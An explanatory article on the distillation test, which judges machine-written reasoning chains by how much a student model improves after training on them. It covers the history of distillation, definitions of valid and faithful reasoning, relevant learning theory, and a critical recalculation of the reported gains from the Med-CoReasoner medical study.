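# Using model distillation to judge whether machine-generated reasoning is valid

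## What is the distillation test, and what is it meant to measure?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. The distillation test is an indirect way of judging that reasoning. Researchers train a second, usually smaller model on it and check whether the second model then answers questions better. Engineers originally developed this technique, called distillation, to make small models that perform nearly as well as big ones.

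### Reasoning chains

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a single pass of calculation over everything written so far, with a fixed number of stages however hard the problem is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can get around this limit by writing out steps, because later passes can build on the partial results in the text. The steps before the answer form a reasoning chain, which many papers call a "chain of thought", "trace" or "rationale".

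Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) popularised the practice in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples before a question and let the model continue in the same way. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The chain of thought states that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 before giving the answer, 11. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), needed only eight such examples to reach the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems.

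In one control condition, the chain came after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no chain at all. In another, a row of dots replaced the chain, and accuracy was no better. The benefit therefore seems to depend on writing steps with some content before the answer. Even then, small models did not benefit, and the chains they produced were fluent but illogical. Distillation was one attempt to fix this problem in small models.

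### From copying probabilities to copying chains

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Their models were classifiers, which assign a probability to every possible label. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. These small probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other that the label "BMW" alone lacks. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match a larger network,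 which made 67.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation. In one of their methods, the teacher translated the training sentences, and the student trained on those translations as if they were the correct ones. The student therefore needed only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and lost little quality.

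In December 2022, two groups reported training small language models on reasoning chains written by larger ones. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write a chain and an answer for each question. They discarded every chain whose final answer disagreed with the answer key, a step known as answer filtering, and trained much smaller students on the rest. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 33%. The same model scored 5% when only prompted to think step by step, and 15% after training on the answers alone. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, used a similar method with PaLM as the teacher and raised an 11-billion-parameter student's score on GSM8K from 8.11% to 21.99%.

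In a variant of the method, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the student on the answer and the chain as two separate tasks, so that it could later answer without writing a chain. In another variant, *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), the student writes a chain at test time, but the researchers score only the final answer. The method was in industrial use by 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a family of open students on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

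All of this is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. For a question $q$, a chain $c$ of $m$ tokens and an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens, the training procedure adjusts the student to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible. The form is the one in *HEAL* (2026), a recent paper on reasoning distillation:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(c_t \mid q, c_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(a_k \mid q, c, a_{<k})$$

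$P$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. If the chain has 300 tokens and the answer has 5, 300 of the 305 terms come from the chain. No term depends on whether the chain is true, so training moves the student toward false sentences in the same way as correct ones.

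Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights takes a lot of memory. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

### Four things that "good reasoning" can mean

People who call a reasoning chain good may have different properties in mind. In their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found the terms for these properties "highly unstandardized". A constructed example makes it easier to keep the properties apart.

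Suppose an exam question describes a 34-year-old woman with heavy periods, constant tiredness, low haemoglobin, unusually small red blood cells and a blood ferritin of 8 micrograms per litre, and asks for the diagnosis. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron. A model writes this chain:

1. Heavy periods drain iron from the body month after month.
2. Low haemoglobin with small red cells fits a shortage of iron.
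3. Ferritin rises when iron stores fall, which fits her result.
4. The diagnosis is iron deficiency anaemia.

The diagnosis is right, but step 3 is wrong. Blood ferritin falls as the body's iron stores fall, and according to the clinical review *Iron homeostasis in older adults*, iron depletion is the only significant cause of a low reading.

**True steps.** Here the question is whether each statement is correct, taken by itself. Steps 1 and 2 pass and step 3 fails.

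**Steps that support the conclusion** give a reason to believe it. Steps 1 and 2 make the diagnosis likely without step 3. Taken literally, step 3 counts against the diagnosis, because if ferritin rose as iron ran out, a reading as low as 8 would suggest full stores. A chain can also fail to support its conclusion when every step is true. "Ferritin stores iron" and "many women have heavy periods" are both true, but together they give hardly any reason to diagnose this patient with anything.

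A chain is valid when its steps are true and support its conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues use a similar definition, which requires steps to be correct under the rules of the field and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The ferritin chain is invalid by this definition, though a hurried reader might well accept it.

A chain is **faithful** when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some writers instead use the word to mean agreement with the source text. The model might have settled on iron deficiency from the words "heavy periods" alone, in which case the chain would be unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. One could rewrite step 2 to say that the red cells are large, which would point toward a shortage of vitamin B12, and let the model continue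 from there. If it still answers "iron deficiency", that is some evidence that it didn't use step 2. A chain can be faithful without being valid, and vice versa. Correcting step 3 would make the chain valid even if the model had never used the chain to reach its answer. A model that relied on the backwards rule about ferritin would be writing a faithful chain that contains a false statement.

**Usefulness as teaching material.** What matters here is whether a student gets better at answering questions after training on the chain. It is tempting to assume that this follows from validity, but the early results already give some reason for doubt. Magister and colleagues also trained their student on the reference solutions that come with GSM8K, which people wrote, and it reached 19.94%, against 21.99% with PaLM's chains. Few would conclude that PaLM reasoned more soundly than the people did.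 (A gap of two points on a test of 1,319 questions could also be chance.)

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Showing the teacher the correct answer before it wrote its chains, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 16.2 percentage points. Most of the drop came from chains that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. The experiment separates usefulness from having the right final answer, but not cleanly from validity, because such chains are arguably weak on support as well.

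A student model trained on the ferritin chain might learn that heavy periods and small red cells go with iron deficiency, and score better on similar questions. It might also learn the false rule, which would lower its score only on questions that depend on whether ferritin rises or falls.

### Why not just check the chains?

Marking only the final answer gives the ferritin chain full credit, because "iron deficiency anaemia" matches the key. How often a right answer comes with bad reasoning depends heavily on the task. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found 2 that had done so by coincidence. Ho and colleagues checked the chains that had passed answer filtering on a multiple-choice task about dates and found incorrect reasoning in 28% of them. For olympiad-level maths problems, Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% from the ProcessBench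 benchmark. Different people judged different models in these three cases, so the numbers do not form a trend. Multiple choice plausibly raises the rate, because a model can pick the right option by luck.

One remedy is to have someone who knows the subject read the steps, which in medicine requires real expertise. Ferritin does rise in some iron-deficient patients because inflammation, infection and liver disease increase it. *Iron deficiency without anemia*, another clinical review, gives a usual diagnostic threshold of 30 nanograms per millilitre (the same unit as micrograms per litre) and adds that 100 or more may be appropriate in chronic inflammation. A checker who only partly remembers this could easily accept step 3 by mistake.

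Few people have the right knowledge, and their time is expensive. In *MED-COREASONER*, Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a system for medical questions in several languages and recruited four physicians to compare 40 pairs of answers. The training set they made with the same system started from 10,000 questions in Chinese and 10,000 in English, and also covered four more languages. If each reasoning chain took five minutes to read, one physician would need about 1,670 hours, or some 40 working weeks, to read the chains for the Chinese and English questions.

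### The test itself

The distillation test evaluates reasoning chains by training a student model on them instead of having a reader check them. If the student then answers new questions better than it does under some comparison condition, the improvement is taken as evidence that the chains were valid.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers usually count a distillation as a success when the student's answers improve, and use the improvement to assess the student. The distillation test uses the same improvement to judge the teacher's reasoning chains. In January 2026, Gao and colleagues wrote that standard metrics assess only final answers, so they used distillation as a proxy for the validity of the reasoning. They argued that if a chain "embodies valid medical knowledge and logic", a model trained on it should do better.

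The student gain is the student's accuracy after training on the chains minus its accuracy under the comparison condition, so it means little unless the comparison is known. In the experiments of Magister and colleagues, one set of chains produced a gain on GSM8K of 13.9 points over the same student fine-tuned on answers alone, and 2.1 points over the student that learned from the reference solutions.

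Of the four properties, the student gain directly measures only usefulness as teaching material. It is meant to reveal validity, and the phrase "medical knowledge and logic" covers both parts of validity, that the steps are true and that they support the conclusion. The gain cannot measure faithfulness, because the student trains on the text and has no access to the computation behind it. If one teacher worked through the steps and another guessed first and filled them in afterwards, but both wrote the same chains word for word, the student would turn out the same.

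In their sentence, Gao and colleagues reason from valid chains to a better student. A researcher who already has the better student has to reason from the improvement back to the validity of the chains. That inference is only as strong as the grounds for thinking that invalid chains would not have produced the same gain.

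## Why would sound reasoning produce a better student?

The case for the distillation test runs roughly like this:

1. A valid chain contains knowledge and method that the bare answer lacks.
2. A student that trains on such chains absorbs some of that knowledge and method.
3. What it absorbs helps it to answer questions it has never seen.
4. So if a student improves after training on a set of chains, the chains were probably valid.

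The anaemia example illustrates how a chain can hold more than its answer. A student trained on the answer alone sees one patient paired with one diagnosis, while the steps about heavy periods and small red cells apply to many other patients. Ho and colleagues found that training on chains worked better than training on answers alone, which suggests that students absorb something useful from the chains. Whether this affects the score depends on the test. A final answer is a few words long and, as *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* points out, only weakly constrains the much longer chain. A student can therefore learn many things from a chain, true or false, that no test question covers.

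Claims 1 to 3 support the conclusion that if the chains are valid, the student will improve. Claim 4 is the converse, that if the student improves, the chains are valid, and this does not follow. Iron deficiency makes people tired, but a doctor cannot diagnose it from tiredness, because many other things also make people tired. Gao and colleagues rely on the converse when they write that the gains "demonstrate the high quality and generalizability" of the reasoning in their data.

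A better student may still be some evidence of valid chains, just as tiredness is some evidence of iron deficiency. The strength of that evidence depends on how often students improve without valid chains.

### How far a gain should move the odds

Write $V$ for "the chains are sound" and $G$ for "the student improved". Bayes' rule gives the probability that the chains are sound, once the improvement is known:

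$$P(V \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(G \mid V)\,P(V) + P(G \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)}$$

Suppose a researcher starts undecided about whether the reasoning is sound, so that $P(V) = 0.5$, and sound chains produce a gain nine times out of ten. If unsound chains produce a gain two times out of ten, a gain raises the probability of soundness to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If unsound chains do so eight times out of ten, the same gain raises it only to 0.45/0.85, or 0.53.

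Repeating the test is of limited help. A gain multiplies the odds of soundness by 4.5 in the favourable case and by 1.125 in the unfavourable one, so it would take 13 independent gains in the unfavourable case to match one in the favourable case. Gao and colleagues stress that their gains held across several languages, but gains from one teacher and one training recipe are unlikely to be independent. If something other than sound reasoning helps the student in French, it probably helps in Spanish too.

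In the unfavourable case, a failure is more informative than a success. If the student does not improve, the probability that the reasoning is sound drops from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas an improvement raises it only to 0.53.

The calculation treats soundness as all or nothing, whereas a real training set mixes good chains with bad ones. Even so, it shows the argument's weakest point, which is that almost everything depends on $P(G \mid \text{not } V)$. Researchers can only learn that number by training students on chains they know to be wrong, and it changes with how they measure the gain.

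### What goes into a student gain

Let $\mathrm{Acc}(S, D)$ be the share of new questions that student $S$ answers correctly after training on data $D$. For a set of $n$ questions with chains $C_n$ and a comparison condition $B_n$, the student gain is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(S, C_n) - \mathrm{Acc}(S, B_n)$$

The comparison condition could be the same questions with answers only, the same questions with another teacher's chains, or no training at all. If the comparison is with no training, nearly any sensible material in the right format might produce a gain, so $P(G \mid \text{not } V)$ is probably high. Comparing with answers alone at least excludes from the measured gain whatever the student learns from the questions and answers themselves.

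The student and the number of examples matter too. The best evidence on this comes from a study done before researchers began distilling reasoning chains.

### Scoring explanations by what they teach

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler kind of explanation, in which a method highlights the words that supposedly led a classifier to its prediction. Many automatic methods do this, and they disagree badly. When two popular ones, LIME and DeepLIFT, each picked the most important 10% of words in movie reviews, their choices overlapped by 11%, compared with the 10% expected from random picks.

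Pruthi and colleagues proposed to score an explanation by how much it helps a student predict what the teacher will do. They compare the student to someone who hopes to get into graduate school and studies past applications and the committee's decisions. If the committee also explained its decisions, the explanations would be good to the extent that the applicant got better at predicting new ones. For a teacher $f_T$ and a student $f_S$, the simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs on which the two give the same output:

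$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The value of the explanations is how much more accurately a student simulates the teacher when trained with them than when trained on the teacher's outputs alone. This is a student gain scored against the teacher's own outputs.

The student receives explanations during training but not at test time. If it also received them at test time, an explanation method could reveal the teacher's label by highlighting the first word of every review the teacher labels positive and the second word of every review it labels negative. These highlights would explain nothing, but the student could use them to predict the teacher's labels perfectly.

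**People as teachers.** One experiment used movie reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative, marking the passages that supported their verdict. The student was BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The researchers used the marked passages in two ways. Attention regularisation trains the student to give the marked words more weight in its internal calculation. In multitask learning, the student learns to predict the marked words as well as the label. The table gives simulation accuracy in per cent.

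| Training reviews | Labels only | With attention regularisation | With multitask learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 75.2 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

With 600 reviews, the same human explanations produced a gain of 6.0 points when the student used them through attention regularisation and a loss of 0.3 through multitask learning. A researcher who had tried only multitask learning at that size would have concluded that the explanations were worthless. The gain from attention regularisation fell by about half when the number of reviews doubled, presumably because the student could now learn from the labels what it had previously learned from the explanations. On a question-answering task with a model as the teacher, the best gain was 7.9 points with 250 examples and had disappeared by 16,000.

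Pruthi and colleagues then degraded the human explanations by removing marked words at random, in steps from none to all. The more they removed, the worse the student did (a correlation of −0.72). This is evidence that the gain follows the quality of the explanations, although removing words makes an explanation incomplete rather than false, and the authors admit that their notion of quality is simple.

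The main experiment compared seven automatic highlighting methods on a BERT teacher that classified 93.5% of reviews correctly. Highlights based on the teacher's own attention weights did best overall, followed by integrated gradients. With a BERT student and 1,000 reviews, attention-based highlights raised simulation accuracy from 91.5% to 93.9%, while accuracy with LIME highlights was 91.3%. But LIME came first on two existing measures of how the teacher's output changes when it is given only the highlighted words or everything except them.

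Pruthi and colleagues tested whether different students would rank the methods in the same way. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair alike and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Changing settings such as the learning rate and network size within one type of student hardly affected the ranking (τ = 0.95). Between different students, the average τ was 0.65 with attention regularisation and 0.47 with multitask learning. Over all combinations of student and training method, it was 0.52. Pruthi and colleagues call this high agreement, but a τ of 0.52 means that, ties aside, about one pair of methods in four switched order, which seems a lot if the aim is to say which of two explanations is better.

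The cheating highlights mostly failed, as intended, lowering the BERT student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%. But a weaker student, an older kind of network called a BiLSTM, scored higher with them. After training on 4,000 reviews, it scored 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with the cheating ones and 78.1% with the attention-based ones. The paper does not mark the gains from random and cheating highlights as statistically significant, and they had nearly disappeared with 8,000 reviews. Still, a gain this large from random highlights is a reason to include them as a control whenever the student is weak.

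The researchers also tested human students. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 40 reviews with explanations of the model's verdicts and then guessed its verdicts on 20 more. They averaged 75% accuracy with random highlights, 69% with attention-based ones and 68% with LIME, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Pruthi and colleagues score the student against the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. An explanation that reveals a silly rule the teacher really follows would therefore score highly, which makes their measure closer to a test of faithfulness. Reasoning distillation scores the student against the correct answers, so a gain means something different.

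The other difference is that a distilled student usually writes its own chain at test time, whereas the student in *Evaluating Explanations* predicts a label directly from the review. Writing steps gives a model more computation, so a distilled student might improve because it has learned to work in stages, even if the teacher's chains taught it few facts. The variant by Hsieh and colleagues avoids this problem because the student can answer without writing a chain.

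### Explanations as privileged information

Learning theorists studied the value of explanations before language models could write them. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called the idea learning using privileged information. Ordinary training data consist of pairs $(x, y)$, an input and its label. Here the teacher supplies triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is extra information about the input that the student has only during training. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that recognises cancer in biopsy images. Pathologists' written reports on past patients might help the program learn what to look for, even though it will not have reports for new patients.

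They explain the possible benefit with support vector machines, which classify examples by drawing a boundary between two groups. When no boundary separates the groups perfectly, the learner has to estimate both the boundary and how far each training example is from where it should be, so every new example adds an unknown. If a teacher could supply these distances, the excess error after $\ell$ examples would shrink like $1/\ell$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In their illustration, the learner would then need 320 examples instead of 100,000.

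No real teacher knows the distances, but a teacher can provide an $x^*$ from which the student can estimate them. The speed-up then depends on how well the teacher chooses $x^*$. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions under which learning becomes much faster. The bound that Vapnik and Izmailov give depends on how well $x^*$ predicts which examples are hard to classify. The truth of the pathologist's report matters only to the extent that a false report predicts this less well.

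*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) treated this work and the distillation of Hinton and colleagues as cases of one method. Reasoning chains fit the same pattern, since the student has the teacher's chains only during training.

### How many examples a chain is worth

More recent theory deals with reasoning chains directly. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model the teacher as a fixed function that takes a string and outputs the next token. Applying the function $T$ times produces a chain of $T$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. The student is judged only on whether the function it learns gives the same answers.

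The number of examples the student needs depends on how varied the candidate functions are. This variety is usually measured by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can together produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Joshi and colleagues proved that a student with only the final answers may need a number of examples proportional to $d \times T$, while a student with the chains needs at most about $d \times \log T$. The chains help because every token in them is a worked example of the function, so the student doesn't have to guess the intermediate steps.

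Chains can also save computation. One of the simplest generators takes a weighted sum of the most recent bits and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero. A computer can efficiently find weights that fit a set of chains. Joshi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from answers alone if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Later work refined the estimates of how many training examples a student needs. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that this number need not depend on the length of the chain when the student can see the chain. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, showed that a majority vote among several trained models achieves the best possible rate when the vocabulary has only two tokens.

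These bounds depend on the set of candidates. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, asked how much a particular kind of chain reveals. Take every candidate $h$ whose answers are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, and find the one that is hardest to tell apart from the true function $h_\star$. The chain-of-thought information is

$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_h \; -\log P\big[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same chain and the same answer}\big]$$

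With a finite set $H$ of candidates, the following number of examples is enough to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

A made-up example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a student must choose among 1,000 candidate rules for answering questions about anaemia. One wrong candidate differs from the true rule only in that ferritin rises as iron runs out. The direction of the ferritin change affects the answer to only 5% of questions, but it appears in 40% of the reasoning chains. If the student sees only answers, the wrong rule still fits after $m$ questions with probability $0.95^m$, which is 36% after 20 questions. If the student also sees the chains, the probability is $0.6^m$, or less than one in 27,000 after 20 questions.

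If every other wrong candidate is at least as easy to rule out, the student has at least a 95% chance of having eliminated them all once $1{,}000 \times 0.95^m$ drops below 0.05, which takes 194 questions with answers alone. With chains, the expression is $1{,}000 \times 0.6^m$, which drops below 0.05 after 20 questions.

Now suppose the teacher uses the backwards ferritin rule throughout. It gets 5% of the questions wrong, and answer filtering removes those examples. In the remaining data, every answer is right and every chain that mentions the direction has it backwards. The false rule fits this training set perfectly, and the first chain about ferritin rules out the true one. The student will then answer 95% of new questions correctly. If it scored 60% before training, its gain is 35 points, compared with 40 from true chains. A researcher who saw only the 35-point gain would have little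 reason to suspect that the reasoning was wrong.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantees above all assume that the observed chains are exactly those the target function would produce. Under this assumption, Altabaa and colleagues prove that observing chains never increases the number of examples needed to learn. But a chain is "correct" in this sense if it comes from the target function and ends in the right answer, whether or not its sentences are true. A function that produced the same falsehoods every time and always ended with the right answer would also satisfy the assumption. The theorems therefore support a claim about informative chains, which include valid chains but are not limited to them.

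Valid chains are not always very informative, either. Altabaa and colleagues simulated two tasks in which every chain was correct. In one, the student had to learn a small machine that moves between states as it reads a string of ten symbols, and the chain listed the states. One example with a chain was worth roughly 600 without. The other task used weighted sums like those above, and there an example with a chain was worth only five or six without. The size of a gain therefore depends on the task as well as on the quality of the reasoning.

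The guarantee does not hold when no candidate function can reproduce the chains. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate gets every answer right but none matches the chains. A student that tries to match the chains then has no basis for choosing between candidates, and would do better to learn from the answers alone. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses learning from an expert's noisy demonstrations, but leaves open what happens when the errors fall on the pivotal tokens of a long chain, as a false medical premise often would.

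The theorems also assume that all the chains come from a single source. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider two sources that always agree on the answer and always reason correctly, but take different steps. Which source supplies the chain depends on the question. Either source alone would be easy to learn from, but under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably do appreciably better than guessing when the two are mixed, even if every chain is labelled with its source. This is a worst-case result, and students do learn from mixed data in practice. But such data is common. MathInstruct, a collection of maths problems, combines 13 sets of solutions, some written as ordinary explanations and others as computer programs. For pooled data like this, a 0.9 chance that sound chains will produce a gain may be too high.

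## How has the test been run in medicine?

Gao and colleagues ran the distillation test as one of three checks on Med-CoReasoner, a system for answering medical questions in languages other than English. Language models often reason better in English than in the language of the question. But reasoning in English and then translating can leave out local terminology and guidelines, so Med-CoReasoner reasons in both languages and merges the results.

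### How Med-CoReasoner writes a chain

If a question is in Italian, the system first translates it into English. A language model then reasons about each version separately, so that neither chain of reasoning can influence the other. It reduces each chain to an ordered list of medical concepts. In one of the paper's examples, the English list runs from "severe frostbite" through "dry gangrene" to "cellulitis".

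The system uses the English list as the base for the merged list. It scores how close each Italian concept is in meaning to the English ones, with a maximum score of 1. If the best match scores above 0.5, the system inserts the Italian concept next to it. This rule drops any Italian concept without a close English counterpart, which seems odd, since some of those may be the local knowledge the method is meant to keep. The system also looks up related passages in the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, and the model writes its answer in Italian from the merged list and the passages.

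With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, this procedure raised the average accuracy of the system's own answers across eight languages from 84.1% to 88.6% on one set of medical exam questions and from 71.4% to 77.4% on a harder one. To judge the reasoning behind these answers, Gao and colleagues trained student models on it.

### Old explanations and new ones

The training questions came from MMedBench, a collection of 53,566 multiple-choice medical questions in Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Qiu, Wu and colleagues assembled it from existing exams for *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (2024) and had GPT-4 write an explanation for each question. They gave GPT-4 the question, the options and the correct answer, and asked for 100 words on why to choose that option.

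These explanations were already useful for training student models. Qiu and colleagues trained three student models on answers alone and then on answers with explanations, which raised average accuracy by 2.3, 2.4 and 4.1 points. Human reviewers also accepted 94.7% of a sample from the test set. They checked whether each explanation agreed with the correct answer and gave a reason for it instead of repeating it, which is less strict than checking every medical statement.

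Gao and colleagues object that GPT-4 wrote the explanations by working backwards from the answer, so they lack the uncertainty and the weighing of alternatives found in real diagnosis. They used Med-CoReasoner, now running on the smaller GPT-5-mini, to answer the training questions without the answer key. They took 10,000 questions each in Chinese and English and every available question in the other four languages. After they filtered the examples by answer, 24,468 remained, compared with about 45,000 in the original set. The reasoning chains in the new set, MMed-Reason, are Med-CoReasoner's final written responses, so the student models were not trained on the two separate chains used to produce them.

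The students were Gemma-7B-it, a Google model, and two Qwen models from Alibaba with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger Qwen model appears as Qwen3 in the paper's text and as Qwen2.5 in its results tables. Gao and colleagues used LoRA to train each student once on the original explanations and once on the new chains, with three passes through the data each time. The student gain is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with the original explanations and then with the new chains.

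| Language | Gemma 7B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 56.07 → 52.38 | 81.47 → 78.78 | 84.47 → 82.89 |
| English | 52.16 → 52.08 | 61.67 → 62.37 | 71.48 → 75.73 |
| French | 34.89 → 40.03 | 47.72 → 54.66 | 64.15 → 72.03 |
| Japanese | 34.67 → 41.71 | 48.74 → 56.78 | 66.33 → 68.34 |
| Russian | 63.28 → 64.45 | 69.53 → 70.31 | 75.39 → 75.78 |
| Spanish | 57.51 → 58.06 | 67.18 → 69.22 | 78.77 → 82.39 |

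Gao and colleagues report average gains of 1.94, 2.82 and 2.86 points. All three students improved by more than 5 points in French, and all three got worse in Chinese. Gao and colleagues attribute the Chinese losses to having sampled only part of the Chinese data. They attribute the French gains to the format of the exam, in which some questions have several correct options, so a student has to judge each one carefully.

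### Recalculating the gains

Some of the printed differences do not match the scores next to them. For Gemma, the paper prints a Russian gain of 0.55 where the scores give 1.17, and a Spanish gain of 3.48 where they give 0.55. For the smaller Qwen model, it prints a Chinese loss of 3.18 where the scores give 2.69. The six-language averages are also off, and recomputing them from the scores gives gains of 1.7, 2.6 and 2.8 points. These errors are small and do not change the overall pattern of results.

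The choice of average matters more. Gao and colleagues weight each language equally, although the test sets differ greatly in size. Qiu and colleagues report 8,518 test questions in total, 199 of them Japanese. The English test has 1,273. The other sizes can be inferred as 3,426 questions in Chinese, 622 in French, 256 in Russian and 2,742 in Spanish. These bring the total to exactly 8,518, and with them nearly every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

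Given these sizes, the smaller Qwen model lost 92 correct answers in Chinese and gained 126 in the other five languages combined. That is a net gain of 34 answers out of 8,518, or 0.4 points. The next table gives each student's average gain in points, calculated in four ways.

| Student | As printed | Recomputed, languages weighted equally | Every question weighted equally | Every question weighted equally, without Chinese |
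|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1.94 | 1.7 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.82 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 2.86 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

Weighting each language equally is reasonable for a project about disparities between languages, but it makes one Japanese question count as much as 17 Chinese ones, and chance affects scores most on small test sets. The smaller Qwen model's 8-point gain in Japanese amounts to 16 questions. If the two scores came from independent samples of 199 questions, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true gain could easily be zero. Both versions of the student answered the same questions, so a paired analysis, which looks at the questions where their answers differ, would probably give a narrower margin. But that requires the individual answers, and it would still not account for chance variation between training runs.

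The same rough calculation gives a margin of 5.5 points for the smaller Qwen model's 6.9-point gain in French, so that gain is harder to dismiss as chance. The larger Qwen model's gains in English, French and Spanish also exceed their margins, as do the two smaller students' losses in Chinese. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, and the new training set probably helped in some languages and hurt in Chinese.

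### Does the smaller Chinese sample explain the losses?

Missing training data may well explain a large part of the Chinese losses. The number of Chinese training examples fell by 69%, from 27,400 to 8,627, a much larger cut than in any other language. French lost 26% of its examples and English 7%. This explanation is untested, because nobody trained a student on the original explanations for the same 8,627 Chinese questions. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the missing data and how much from the new chains.

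If the sample accounts for the entire loss, the Chinese results are not evidence for or against the reasoning, and the last column of the table is the fairest summary. All three students improve in that column, but the evidence covers only 60% of the test questions.

The sampling that may have caused the Chinese losses could also explain some of the gains in other languages. Chinese made up 61% of the original training set and 35% of the new one, so every other language had a larger share. A small student that spends less of its training on Chinese might improve in Japanese or French for that reason alone.

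Answer filtering also changed the mix of questions. It kept 95% of the 10,000 English questions but only 74% of the French ones. The missing French questions are presumably the harder ones, and may include many with several correct options, since a system has to get every option right to pass. This makes it less clear that the students improved in French because they had seen careful reasoning about such questions.

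### What else changed besides the reasoning

Even if the gains are real, they come from a comparison that changed almost everything about the chains at once. GPT-4 wrote the old explanations in 2024 or earlier, with access to the answer, and they were about 100 words long. A newer model wrote the new chains without access to the answer, following a list of concepts and drawing on passages from a medical reference work. Filtering then removed every new chain that ended in a wrong answer.

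Any of these changes might improve a student, and some have little to do with fusing two languages. The experiment did not include a student trained on plain GPT-5-mini reasoning, without the second language, the merged list or the reference passages. If such a student had done equally well, the improvement would have come from the newer model or from hiding the answer. Hiding the answer alone could plausibly have a large effect, since showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's score by 16.2 points in the competition maths experiment described earlier.

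Gao and colleagues removed parts of Med-CoReasoner one at a time. Removing the English chain lowered accuracy on the difficult exam questions, and removing the local-language chain made long-form answers in African languages worse. But in these experiments they measured the system's own answers and trained no new students, so the results don't show which part made the chains better for students to learn from.

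Inferring validity from the gain is also difficult because the comparison can show at most that one set of chains taught more than the other. Even the worse set helped Qiu and colleagues' student models, and the better set might still contain many false steps.

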